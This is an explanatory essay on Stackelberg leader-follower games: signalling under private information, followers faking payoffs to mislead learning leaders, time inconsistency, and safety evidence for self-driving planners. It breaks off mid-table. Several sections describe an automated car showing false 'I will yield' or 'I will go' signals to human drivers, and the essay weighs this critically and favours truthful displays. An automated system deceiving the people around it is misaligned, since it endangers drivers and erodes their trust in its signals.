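In this version of Stackelberg's two-firm game, the firms have no costs and the price is *D* − *Q*, where *Q* is total output. *D* is 16, 12 or 9. The leader knows which, but the follower knows only the probability of each. If both knew that *D* was 12, the leader would produce 6 and the follower 3, for profits of 18 and 9.

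Now suppose the follower treats an output of 6 as proof that *D* is 12. A leader who knows that *D* is really 16 could also produce 6. The follower would produce 3, the price would be 7 and the leader would earn 42, compared with 32 if it produced its honest output of 8. The follower can foresee this, so it won't believe an output of 6. To be believed, a leader with *D* = 12 has to produce so little that a leader with *D* = 16 wouldn't want to copy it, which means no more than 4. A leader with *D* = 9 has to cut its output for the same reason. In the equilibrium with the smallest cuts, the firms do the following:

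| Demand (*D*) | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | 2.58 | 3.21 | 8.3 | 10.3 |

When *D* is 12, the leader's advantage disappears, and when *D* is 9, the follower earns more. If *D* is 16 in 5% of cases, 12 in 15% and 9 in 80%, the leader earns an average of 10.6 and the follower 11.5. The follower still learns the true demand, but the leader has to give up profit to convince it. If the leader could prove what *D* was, it would earn an average of 12.4.

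Gal-Or was the first to analyse this problem, in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (1987). In her model, the leader cuts its output to signal low demand, but the follower can still work out what the leader knows unless the leader's information is worthless. The follower does better than the leader under a wide range of conditions in this model. A Japanese survey, *不確実性下の数量競争における先行者利益の理論研究* (2021), adds that the follower can adapt to demand better than the leader because it has the leader's information as well as its own by the time it chooses.

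When more than two firms choose in sequence, those in the middle earn the least. In *Second mover disadvantages in a three-player Stackelberg game with private information* (Shinkai, 2000), the third firm earns the most and the second the least. *Stackelberg versus Cournot oligopoly with private information* (2021) extends the analysis to any number of firms. The last firm earns more than the first if there are at most four firms or if their information is poor enough. Buyers are also worse off, because total output is lower and the price higher than if all the firms had chosen simultaneously. With full information, having a leader increases total output.

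Whether a firm should lead can therefore depend on how much better informed it is than its rival. *First versus Second-Mover Advantage with Information Asymmetry* (Rasmusen and Yoon, 2010) studies firms deciding whether to enter a new market. A modest information advantage can favour moving first, because the firm may be able to shut its rival out. When the advantage is large, both firms prefer to wait, the better-informed one to avoid revealing its information and the other to learn from its rival's move.

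### Followers who pretend to be another type

A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try to learn them by watching how the follower responds. The follower may then have a reason to respond dishonestly.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that amounts to dividing 1 unit. The leader commits to keeping *x*, and the follower either accepts 1 − *x* or walks away. If the follower walks away, the leader gets nothing and the follower gets a fixed amount, say 0.1. A leader who knows this amount keeps 0.9. But if the follower rejects every offer below 0.9 while the leader is learning, the leader concludes that the amount is 0.9 and keeps only 0.1, which raises the follower's payoff from 0.1 to 0.9.

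Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can steer a learning leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee whatever the follower does. The simplest way is to respond well to the commitment the follower wants and as harmfully as possible to every other one. A leader might notice that no real preferences would produce such behaviour. But they also show that there is always a consistent set of fake payoffs that leads to the same outcome, and that a computer can find it quickly.

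In the two-car game, Car 1's maximin payoff is −5/6. Car 2's favourite outcome, in which Car 2 goes and Car 1 yields, gives Car 1 a payoff of 0. Because this is higher than Car 1's maximin payoff, Car 2 can bring the outcome about just by acting like a driver who never yields.

The theorem leaves out what the follower loses by pretending while the leader is learning. Suppose the two cars meet every morning and Car 1 tests Car 2 by going. An ordinary driver in Car 2 who wants to seem stubborn has to accept a crash. The driver loses 10 in the crash and gains 1 from the reputation on each later morning, so pretending is worthwhile only after more than ten mornings. If Car 1 tests by edging forward instead, the driver loses almost nothing by seeming stubborn, so the leader is easier to fool when its tests are safer.

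### Menus that make lying pointless

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, look for ways to protect the leader. In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. Catching the poacher is worth 1 to the ranger in Area 1 and 0.99 in Area 2, and missing him costs 1. A caught poacher gets −1. There are two equally likely types:

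| | Successful attack on Area 1 | Successful attack on Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Type A** | 3 | 1/3 |
| **Type B** | 1 | 1 |

Against type A, the ranger should patrol Area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher's expected payoff is then 0 in either area. If he breaks the tie in the ranger's favour, he attacks Area 1, and the ranger's expected payoff is 1/2. Against type B, the ranger should split her time evenly, which gives both sides 0. If the poachers are honest, the ranger averages 1/4.

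But a type A poacher does better by acting like type B. The ranger then patrols each area half the time, and the poacher gets an average of 1 instead of 0 by attacking Area 1. The ranger now gets 0 against both types.

Gan and colleagues propose that the ranger commit in advance to a menu with one plan for each type of poacher she might face. She keeps the same two plans, except that she now spends slightly more than half her time in Area 1 when the poacher seems to be type B. A real type B poacher then prefers Area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by only 0.005. A type A poacher pretending to be type B must also attack Area 2, where his expected payoff is −1/3. He does better by being honest, so the ranger's average payoff returns to almost 1/4.

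This solution depends on the poacher keeping up his pretence even when he attacks. If he can drop it once the ranger has chosen her plan, he will attack Area 1 and get a payoff of 1. Gan and colleagues leave this case to future work, but they expect a menu to do at least as well as a single plan for all types. In this example, a single plan gives the ranger a payoff of 0.

The leader can also design the menu so that no type gains by lying. Gan and colleagues prove that such a menu always exists and that the best one is never worse for the leader than a single plan for everyone. Random entries can improve it further. In another example, with three types of poacher, no menu without random entries gives the ranger more than 1/3, but one with them gives her 2/3. One type doesn't care which area he attacks, so the ranger can toss a coin to decide where to steer him, and an impostor who wants a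 particular area would end up in the wrong one half the time.

Finding the best menu, or even one reasonably close to it, is NP-hard in general. However, a linear program can quickly find the best menu if entries can be random and every type must do best by reporting honestly. The leader must know the list of possible types to build any of these menus. Birmpas and colleagues let the follower fake any payoffs and leave countermeasures as an open problem.

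The danger may be smaller in practice than these examples suggest. When Gan and colleagues simulated random games, a leader who naively trusted the follower usually did almost as well as one facing an honest follower, though the losses grew with the number of follower types.

One reason is that some lies help the leader. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest follower would always defect, so the leader defects too and both get −2. If the follower convincingly acts like someone who enjoys mutual cooperation, the leader cooperates and both get −1. Such cases are common in random games, but a poacher and a ranger have much less to gain from each other's success.

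### Leaders who deceive learning followers

A leader can also take advantage of a follower who is learning. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies followers that use an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The algorithm picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the option's average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for options tried less often.

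The leader first plays in a way that raises the average payoff of one of the follower's options. The leader then switches to a plan that benefits itself and makes that option a poor choice for the follower. The follower keeps choosing it until enough bad results have pulled the average down. In games that meet certain conditions, this gives the leader a higher total payoff than it could get by committing to the best fixed plan against a fully informed follower. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* doesn't claim that this works in every game. It couldn't work in the two-car game, because a leader facing an ordinary, fully informed follower already gets 1, the highest payoff in the table.

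## Why players switch strategy midway

Strategy switching happens when a player who meant to keep to its first choice drops it because of something it has learned since. Most players who change course do so in this way, but a leader who sets out to exploit a learning follower plans the change from the start. In the two-car game, a face-off ends if one car switches, but if both switch at once they end up in another face-off.

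### Two cars that keep changing their minds

Suppose both cars have chosen Go and there is still time to stop. Each driver looks at the other's last choice and picks the best response to it. If they revise in turn, the driver of Car 1 sees Car 2 going and yields. The driver of Car 2 sees this and keeps going, so the conflict ends after one step.

If both drivers revise their choices at the same instant, each sees the other going, so both yield. Then each sees the other yielding, so both go. They alternate between going and yielding forever, although each driver always makes the best response to what they last saw.

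Now suppose each car switches with probability *s* in each round, independently of the other. A round ends the face-off if exactly one car switches, which happens with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). The chance that the face-off survives *n* rounds is therefore

$$\big(1 - 2s(1-s)\big)^n$$

| Chance that each car switches | Chance that a round ends the face-off | Unresolved after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
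| 10% | 18% | 37% |
| 30% | 42% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 18% | 37% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Two very responsive drivers, who each switch 90% of the time, are as unlikely to resolve a face-off as two very stubborn ones, who each switch 10% of the time. The responsive drivers usually both switch and the stubborn ones usually both stay, so the face-off continues either way. If one driver switches 90% of the time and the other 10%, a round is much more likely to end the face-off, with a probability of 82%.

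Drivers would not choose *s* = 50% on their own. When both cars are going, each driver wants the other to switch, because the one who switches gets 0 and the other gets 1. When both are yielding, each driver wants to switch, because the one who switches gets through first. If each driver therefore switches only 10% of the time when both are heading for the gap, both will still be heading for it in 81% of those rounds.

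Real drivers, unlike those in the model, have limited time to yield. As calculated earlier, a driver travelling at 15 metres per second may need 34 metres to stop. From 80 metres away, that leaves about three seconds before it is too late to yield. With one revision per second and *s* = 90%, 55% of face-offs would still be unresolved by then, compared with 12.5% at *s* = 50%. This is a rough guide, because the cars would slow down whenever they yielded, giving the drivers more time.

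The model also leaves out inertia, although a car that has begun to brake can't return to its old speed at once. It keeps the payoffs fixed, but stopping gets harder as the cars get closer. The drivers in it never think ahead, though doing so doesn't necessarily help. If both cars are going and each driver expects the other to yield in the next round, each does best to keep going, and they crash.

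In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) discuss how two drivers at a junction can repeatedly speed up together or slow down together. They argue that automated cars can reach agreement by deciding again and again, but that people can't realistically change strategy several times within a few seconds. A planner may therefore be wrong to assume that the human driver will keep adjusting.

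### Plans that stop being best

A player can also want to switch when nothing unexpected has happened. A plan is time-inconsistent if it was best when announced but is no longer best once partly carried out.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government doesn't want anyone to build. Suppose an empty plain is worth 0 to everyone. If people build houses there and the government builds levees, the government loses 3 and the residents gain 2. Without levees, the houses flood, and the government loses 8 and the residents lose 5.

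The government would like to announce that it will never build levees to protect a floodplain. If people believed this, they would not build houses there, and the government would get 0. But if the houses were already there, the government would rather pay 3 for levees than lose 8 to flooding. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up with −3. To avoid this, it would need a binding restriction on itself or on the people, such as a law against building on the floodplain.

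Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone use it.

Kydland and Prescott show where the conflict comes from with two periods. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies in the two periods, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be what people do in response. Society's payoff is $S(x_1, x_2, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. People look ahead, so their first decision $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ depends on the later policy too, and their second is $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. When the second period arrives, $x_1$ has already happened, so the government chooses $\pi_2$ to satisfy

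$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0$$

A government that could bind itself at the start would also count the effect of $\pi_2$ on $x_1$:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0$$

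The two conditions agree only if the extra term is zero, either because the later policy doesn't affect people's earlier decisions or because those decisions don't matter to society. In the flood plain example, the extra term is the effect of the "no levees" policy on whether anyone builds. Once people have built, the policy can no longer affect that decision.

Kydland and Prescott's main application is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and society's loss is the square of inflation plus four times unemployment:

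| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 16 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 24 |

A government's best choice is to create 2% inflation whatever people expect, even after it has convinced them to expect none. People learn to expect the 2%, so unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 2%.

This happens even though the government chooses what is best at each moment, with a correct view of the future. Kydland and Prescott conclude that it should follow rules instead of using "discretion", the word in their title for choosing the best action case by case.

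Kydland and Prescott also looked at policymakers who don't fully understand the economy. These policymakers estimate a model from past data and choose the best policy under that model. People adapt to the policy, the model no longer fits, and the policymakers have to estimate it again. In some examples this cycle never settled down, much like the two cars that keep reacting to each other's last choice, and attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable. In most examples it did settle, but on the policy that was best at each moment and worse overall.

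### Fixed plans and rules that respond

In a leader-follower game with many steps, the leader in an open-loop plan announces its whole sequence of actions at the start. In a feedback plan, the leader leads one stage at a time, and each action depends on the current state of the game. Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, used a small two-stage game to study players whose actions depend on the state.

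Stackelberg's two firms show the difference if the follower has to act early. Suppose Firm 2 must build its factory this year, which fixes its output, while Firm 1 produces next year. Firm 1 announces that it will produce 6. If Firm 2 believes this, it builds a factory for 3. But once the factory is built, Firm 1 will be tempted, as described in the first section, to produce 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18.

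Firm 2 can foresee that Firm 1 will choose its best response to whatever factory Firm 2 builds. Firm 2 therefore builds for 6, Firm 1 produces 3, and the profits are 9 for Firm 1 and 18 for Firm 2. Although Firm 1 spoke first, it has become the follower because it can still change its output once Firm 2 is committed.

Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, explains why the leader is the player tempted to switch. As long as the leader keeps to its announced plan, the follower faces an ordinary optimisation problem, so the rest of the follower's best plan stays best as time passes. But the leader's plan is partly meant to influence the follower's early moves. Once those moves are over, the leader can get more from the rest of the game with a new plan.

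A leader that can recompute its plan at regular intervals may carry out only the first part of each plan before replacing it, and Cruz warns that the strategies "may fluctuate". Geary's simulated cars worked similarly, carrying out only the first tenth of each plan.

A feedback plan avoids this because the leader works backwards from the last stage. At every stage it takes its own later choices as given, so it has no reason to revise them later. But it can't influence the follower with promises about later stages. Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) report that Simaan and Cruz's example had already shown that such a leader may do no better than it would without the lead. Firm 1 does no better either, because its first announcement changes nothing when Firm 2 can foresee what it will do.

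In *Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games*, Ni, Liu and Zhang (2022) nevertheless defend open-loop plans. A feedback plan requires the players to know the state of the game in every period, while an open-loop plan requires them to know only the starting state. An open-loop plan also lets the leader lead over the whole game instead of one stage at a time.

Ni and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong time consistency. A weakly consistent plan remains best as long as everyone has kept to it so far, while a strongly consistent plan remains best whatever has happened. For example, Car 1's plan to drive through the gap at a steady speed is still best once Car 2 has yielded, but not if Car 2 has entered the gap. The rule "go if the gap is free and otherwise wait" works in either case. Feedback plans are strongly consistent.

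Ni and colleagues get an open-loop plan that is at least weakly consistent by treating the leader at each moment as a separate player who controls only the current action. Each player takes into account what later ones will do, and none has a reason to depart from the resulting plan. For games in which the state changes linearly and the costs are quadratic, Ni and colleagues find the exact conditions under which one such plan exists.

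Mino's *On Time Consistency in Stackelberg Differential Games* describes a class of games in which the leader's open-loop plan is time-consistent and coincides with the feedback plan. The two-car game is a simple case, since a car that goes while the other yields has no reason to change its plan. If the drivers switch, it is because they disagreed about who leads or have learned something new.

### When a wrong belief costs less than the truth

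A car has good reason to replan when it learns during an encounter that the other driver is more cautious than it had assumed. Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) show in *When the Correct Model Fails* that the car would not always have done better by knowing this from the start.

In the model, a leader and a follower act over *T* steps, and both players' actions change a shared state, such as their positions and speeds. The follower always responds according to its true best-response function, $b^*$. The leader doesn't know this function, so it starts with a belief about it, $b^1$, and announces the plan that would be best if $b^1$ were true. The follower responds to this plan. At step τ the leader receives a new belief, $b^2$, and announces a new plan for the remaining steps, and the follower responds to that plan instead.

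Let $J$ be the leader's cost. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues ask whether the leader always does at least as well by holding the true belief throughout, which would mean that

$$J_{0:\tau-1}(b^*) + J_{\tau:T}(b^*) \;\le\; J_{0:\tau-1}(b^1) + J_{\tau:T}(b^2) \quad \text{for all } b^1, b^2$$

With open-loop plans, a leader with the true belief does not always do best, because of time inconsistency. It chooses its first actions as part of a plan for all *T* steps but drops that plan at step τ, so those actions may be a poor choice for the steps in which it uses them. A wrong belief can lead to actions that work better over those steps. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues prove that the true belief is best after the update if both beliefs have brought the game to the same state by then, but the states usually differ.

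One of their examples has five steps with an update after three. The leader keeps the same belief throughout but makes a new plan at the update. The wrong belief makes it think that acting costs the follower less than it really does:

| Leader's belief | Cost before the update | Cost after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1,443.2 | 50.7 | 1,493.9 |
| Wrong | 1,227.7 | 162.9 | 1,390.6 |

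The wrong belief reduces the leader's losses in the first three steps. It also leaves the game in a worse state at the update, which increases the leader's losses afterwards. The early reduction is larger, so the leader's total loss is about 7% lower.

Feedback plans are time-consistent, so a different argument applies. A feedback leader picks the best action at each stage, given what it will do later. It might do better if it could bind itself to a different set of rules covering all the stages together. If a wrong belief makes the leader follow those rules, the mistake has the same effect as a commitment. The proof assumes that such a belief exists, and a second example shows that such beliefs do occur.

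In that example, both players want to bring a number back to zero, and pushing it takes effort. At each step, a leader with the true belief makes a correction of about 0.31 times the current gap, while a leader who greatly overestimates how eager the follower is corrects by only about 0.01 times the gap. The follower then does more of the pushing, and the leader's cost falls from 347.2 to 299.4. Similarly, the leader in Varian's public-good game gives little and leaves the follower to make up the difference.

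In an even simpler case, the two firms choose their outputs simultaneously, but Firm 1 is convinced that Firm 2 will produce nothing. Firm 1 therefore produces 6. If Firm 2 knows about this belief, it does best to produce 3, and Firm 1 earns 18, the Stackelberg leader's profit, instead of the 16 it would earn with correct expectations. If Firm 1 had instead overestimated Firm 2's output, the mistake would have reduced its profit.

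To find out how often this matters, Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated a leader that tries to follow a path while keeping away from a follower, which may track, avoid or ignore the leader. They compared a leader that always assumes the same follower type with an adaptive leader that infers the type from the follower's movements. Each experiment had 1,000 runs of 20 steps, with random starting positions and paths.

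The true belief always gave the lowest cost when the follower ignored the leader, but a wrong belief sometimes did better when the follower was tracking or avoiding the leader. With open-loop plans, this happened more often when the leader updated more often, as would be expected if the cause is that leaders drop their plans. With feedback plans, how often the leader updated made no difference.

On average, though, the true belief came closest to the best result, and wrong beliefs usually did much worse. The adaptive leader also did nearly as well as possible. A designer therefore has no reason to give a car false beliefs on purpose, since choosing a helpful mistake in advance would require knowing the truth. The result is a warning to testers that when a car scores better after its prediction model gets worse, it may have benefited from an accidental commitment.

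### Left turns at a Shanghai junction

In the simulations, the leader's announcements determined what each player knew and when. On a road, drivers often start to act before they know each other's intentions. Liu and colleagues argue that planning methods that ignore the order in which players receive information and act can lead to strategy switching, and so to danger. They base this on how the models work and don't measure how often drivers switch.

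They studied unprotected left turns, in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic that no signal stops. Their data come from an hour and a half of aerial video of one junction in Shanghai, filmed on a weekday afternoon. The video contains 484 encounters between a car turning left and a car going straight.

A recording shows which car went first but not what the drivers originally intended. If both first intended to go, one usually gives way by the end. Liu and colleagues therefore inferred the drivers' first intentions from how their speeds changed during the encounter.

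They then estimated the payoffs that would make those intentions most likely. The payoffs depend on a driver's acceleration and, if the other car goes first, on the acceleration needed to avoid a collision. For example, a driver travelling at 8 metres per second, 20 metres from the crossing point, has to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared if the other car needs 4 seconds to clear it. To account for unmeasured factors, the model assumes that drivers choose better options more often, but not always.

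Liu and colleagues fitted this model to simultaneous and sequential versions of the game. The version in which the car going straight moves first fitted best, predicting 83.3% of cases correctly, with a root-mean-square error of 0.409. These two figures appear to be the same result, since 0.409 squared is 16.7%, the share of wrong predictions. This version also had less trouble with multiple equilibria.

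The better fit is a good reason to use the sequential model at this junction, but it doesn't prove that the car going straight decides first. That car normally has priority, so a model that makes it the leader may just reflect a traffic rule both drivers know. In the recordings described earlier, vehicles on crossing or opposing paths changed speed almost simultaneously in 34% to 55% of encounters. A model with a fixed leader can predict who will give way without describing when each driver decided.

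### A display on the outside of the car

Liu and colleagues next supposed that the car going straight was automated and had an external human-machine interface (EHMI), a display that shows other road users what the car is about to do. In their simulator, a red arrow meant the car was trying to go first, and a green arrow meant it was trying to yield. They showed each arrow for at least two seconds so that drivers had time to read it.

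A display like this could stop the cars from flipping between face-offs. If the automated car shows its choice and keeps to it for two seconds, the human driver can respond, so the two revise in turn instead of simultaneously. In the revision model, revising in turn resolves a face-off in one step.

The display turns the encounter into a signalling game, in which a sender with private information sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief from it and then acts. Here the sender is the automated car, and its private information is its own next move. In the standard version, chance determines the sender's type, but Liu and colleagues let the car choose it and assume that the human driver believes every signal.

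The automated car first works out which outcome would give the two drivers the highest total payoff. In 47 of the 484 encounters (9.7%), the fitted model predicted a different outcome, and a truthful signal could change it to the better one. In these cases, the average total payoff rose from 2.67 to 4.39. Most of the gain went to the human driver, whose average payoff rose from 1.13 to 2.63, while the automated car's rose from 1.54 to 1.75.

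These averages combine gains and losses. Both drivers gained in only four of the 47 encounters. In 21, the human driver gained and the automated car lost. In the other 22, the automated car gained and the human driver lost an average of 1.23. Even an honest display can therefore leave a driver worse off.

### False signals with good intentions

Benevolent deception means deliberately giving someone a false belief, mainly to benefit that person or both sides. Earlier research on dishonest cars mostly assumed they were selfish. In a simulation that Liu and colleagues review, selfish cars sent false information to a roadside controller to get through a junction first. This reduced the junction's capacity, although it occasionally helped traffic when some lanes were much busier than others.

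In Liu and colleagues' version, the automated car lies about who will go first in order to widen the gap between the cars:

1. The car plans to go first but shows that it will yield.
2. The human driver believes this and expects the car to slow down.
3. The driver would still rather wait, and now brakes harder so as to pass behind a car that seems to be slowing.
4. The automated car goes first as planned, and the human driver arrives later than they otherwise would have.

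The car can also lie in the other direction, signaling that it will go first when it plans to yield. A human driver who still prefers to go then speeds up to clear the junction sooner.

In the fitted model, a lie would succeed in 40 of the 484 encounters, or 8.3%. In 28 of these, the human driver was to wait and was typically moving slowly but speeding up. In the other 12, the human driver was to go first and was typically moving fast with lower acceleration. These results come from the model because no car in the video had a display.

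The third step is the most likely to fail, because it requires a driver who would wait even for a car that is going to yield. The drivers in the two-car game would not wait, since their best response to Yield is Go. If Car 1 shows that it will yield and then goes, Car 2 also goes and they crash. If Car 1 shows that it will go and then yields, Car 2 also yields and neither car moves.

The automated car therefore has to know in advance which drivers will wait anyway. Suppose that widening the gap gains it an extra 0.1, a tenth of what it gains by going first, and that it can't stop in time if the human driver enters the junction. With the two-car payoffs, a false "I will yield" is worthwhile only if the driver responds by going in fewer than about one in 110 cases. The fitted model was wrong about one encounter in six. The margin for error is small, although the model's predictions may be better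 for the encounters in which a lie seems promising, and a real car could often still brake.

The benefit is also modest. Liu and colleagues measure safety by post-encroachment time, the time between one car passing the crossing point and the other reaching it. They treat anything under three seconds as dangerous. In the dangerous encounters, the lie raised the average time from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the automated car went first, and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds when the human driver did.

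In two trajectories simulated in more detail, the gap grew from 2.7 to 3.4 seconds and from 2.8 to 3.9 seconds. But the researchers set the human driver's reaction. They had the driver who was to wait brake at 1.5 metres per second squared without the lie and at 2.5 with it, so the gap was bound to widen. The simulation shows how large the benefit would be if drivers reacted this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

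### Twenty-four drivers in a simulator

Liu and colleagues tested how people react by asking 24 licensed drivers aged 21 to 27 to turn left in a virtual-reality simulator. Each drove with no display, with one that always showed true information, and with one that followed the signalling game and so might show false information. Liu and colleagues warned half of the drivers about this possibility beforehand and did not tell the other half.

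Among the drivers who had received no warning, the average gap was 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 seconds with the truthful display and 3.40 seconds with the display that might be false. The truthful display therefore accounted for 0.47 seconds of the 0.60-second increase, and allowing false signals added only 0.13 seconds.

That last step is too small to rely on with 12 drivers. Liu and colleagues point out that the gap widened for six of them with the possibly false display, from 2.92 seconds to 3.59. If the averages weight each driver equally, the gap for the other six must have narrowed from about 3.6 seconds to 3.2. An even split is what one would expect if the false signals had made no difference.

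After each drive, the participants rated their trust in the display from 0 to 10:

| | Truthful display | Possibly false display |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| **Warned of deception** | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The drivers who received no warning hardly noticed any difference between the two displays. A warning lowered trust by about three points, even when every signal was true. The warned drivers also took longer to get through the junction, and both displays made them slower than no display did.

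With the possibly false display, their gaps were about as wide as the other group's, and with the truthful one they were significantly wider, so the gaps did not become more dangerous. This surprised Liu and colleagues, whose model assumes that drivers believe the display. Wary drivers probably leave more room, in which case distrust delays them more than it endangers them, at least in the short run. The experiment couldn't show what happens when drivers discover a false signal for themselves, perhaps after acting on it and nearly crashing.

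### The price of a display that may be false

The case for benevolent deception depends on drivers not expecting it. A feature built into many cars would be hard to keep secret, because regulators, engineers and accident investigators would all learn about it. Drivers would then have to decide how far to trust the display.

A driver with the two-car payoffs benefits from going only if the chance that the other car also goes is below 1/6. The model recommends a false "I will yield" in 28 of the 484 encounters. If the display showed that message fewer than 168 times in all, more than 1/6 of the messages would be false, and a driver who knew this should ignore them. Drivers may stop relying on the display well before the false share reaches 1/6, since a warning alone lowered their trust.

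Lost trust also affects the encounters in which the display is truthful, and there are 444 of those for every 40 in which a lie would help. For lying to be worthwhile, the average benefit of a successful lie would therefore have to be more than 11 times the average harm from distrust in a truthful encounter. An extra 0.1 to 0.3 seconds in a few encounters is unlikely to be enough if drivers respond to every display by slowing down.

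The automated car could often widen the gap without misleading anyone. If it is going to yield, it can slow slightly more and arrive 0.3 seconds later. The calculation that favours lying holds the automated car's own driving fixed, so the human driver has to make all of the adjustment.

A car that decides in each encounter whether to show the truth is using the kind of discretion that Kydland and Prescott warn against. Each false signal may be the best choice at that moment, because drivers already trust the display. But they trust it because they expect it to be truthful, and a policy of lying whenever it helps changes that expectation. A binding rule that the display always shows the car's real intention gives up a small benefit in 8.3% of encounters to protect the display's usefulness in all of them.

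Liu and colleagues say they are exploring how such signals work, not arguing for their use. They note that some people would accept a deception that benefits everyone, but they advise against controversial strategies while the public is still getting used to automated cars. They recommend that the car show its intention early and truthfully.

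## What a safety claim can rest on

Liu and colleagues' model of left turns in Shanghai mispredicted who would give way in about one in six encounters. That is good for describing traffic, but a car that acted on every prediction could make those errors while crossing another driver's path.

Developers can claim that a leader-follower model predicts other drivers well on average, or that a car that plans with it avoids harm even when a prediction is wrong. Comparing the model's predictions with recorded traffic can support only the first claim.

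### Why equilibrium play doesn't show safety

The definition of an equilibrium puts no limit on the damage to one player if the other doesn't play its part.

Suppose Car 2 yields in 95% of encounters and Car 1 knows this. Car 1's average payoff is 0.45 if it goes and 0 if it yields, so a leader that maximises its payoff goes every time and crashes in one encounter in 20, even though its model and calculation are both correct. As long as the penalty for a crash is finite, however large, such a leader will accept some risk of crashing to go first.

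Showing that a self-driving car is safe through test driving alone is impractical. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They think society will want machines to be 1,000 times safer, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show. Any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

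Simulation has a related weakness. A simulator may reproduce the accident rate of one driving policy and still be wrong about another, because people may react to the new policy in ways the simulator leaves out. This matters a great deal for leader-follower planners, because a model fitted to how people treat hesitant cars may stop fitting once the cars no longer hesitate, much as people's behaviour shifted under Kydland and Prescott's policymakers.

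### A bus in Mountain View and a left turn in San Francisco

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. It was in the far right lane, close to the kerb and preparing to turn right, according to the accident report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016). The car pulled out to get around sandbags in its way and hit a city bus coming from behind, but nobody was hurt. It was moving at less than 2 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus* (2016).

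According to an Associated Press report in The Business Journal (2016), Google said that its car had predicted the bus would yield and that the employee monitoring the car had assumed the same. Google added in its monthly report, quoted in The Robot Report, that the bus driver may have assumed the car would stay put. In the two-car game, this is the outcome where both cars go because each expects the other to yield.

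The record shows that the car acted on a wrong prediction. Google accepted some responsibility and changed its software, but it could only guess what the bus driver expected. The record doesn't show how the software made its prediction. A Stackelberg planner would predict that the bus would slow down *because* the car was moving out, but a simple forecast that buses usually let cars in would have led to the same manoeuvre. The employee also assumed the bus would let the car in, which suggests that a human monitor is a weak safeguard against mistakes that people also make.

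The other crash happened in San Francisco on 3 June 2022. Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, described it in a report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A Cruise car was turning left as a Toyota Prius approached in a lane for buses and right turns. The Prius was going about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. The Cruise car stopped partway through its turn. The Prius went straight instead of turning right, and the two collided.

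Cruise later recalled the software in 80 cars. In its recall notice to the federal regulator, it acknowledged that in some left turns the software could wrongly predict another vehicle's path or react too little when that path suddenly changed. This establishes a defect in prediction, although the Prius driver was also speeding and in the wrong lane. But the software was predicting where the Prius would go, not whether it would give way, so the crash could have happened without any model of leaders and followers. Neither record proves that a Stackelberg planner was in use.

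The Cruise crash also shows a limit of the two-car game, which assumes that a car that yields is always out of the way. A car that stops halfway through a turn has yielded too late and may be in the other driver's path.

### Two leaders on scale-model cars

Experiments can provide evidence that crash reports can't, because the experimenters know which planner each car is using. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) tested two kinds of controller at a crossing. The Nash controller treats the cars as choosing simultaneously, while the Stackelberg controller is set to lead or follow. Both weigh speed, effort and closeness to the other car over the next 1.5 seconds.

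Kataria and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials of each case, checked the software in a virtual vehicle, and then used one-tenth-scale physical cars. In simulation, they measured the smallest distance between the cars, the speed of one of them, and computing time. For the physical cars, they reported computing time and described what happened.

| Assigned roles | Simulation | Physical cars |
|---|---|---|
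| No leader, equal starts | Both stop and stay stopped | Both stop and stay stopped |
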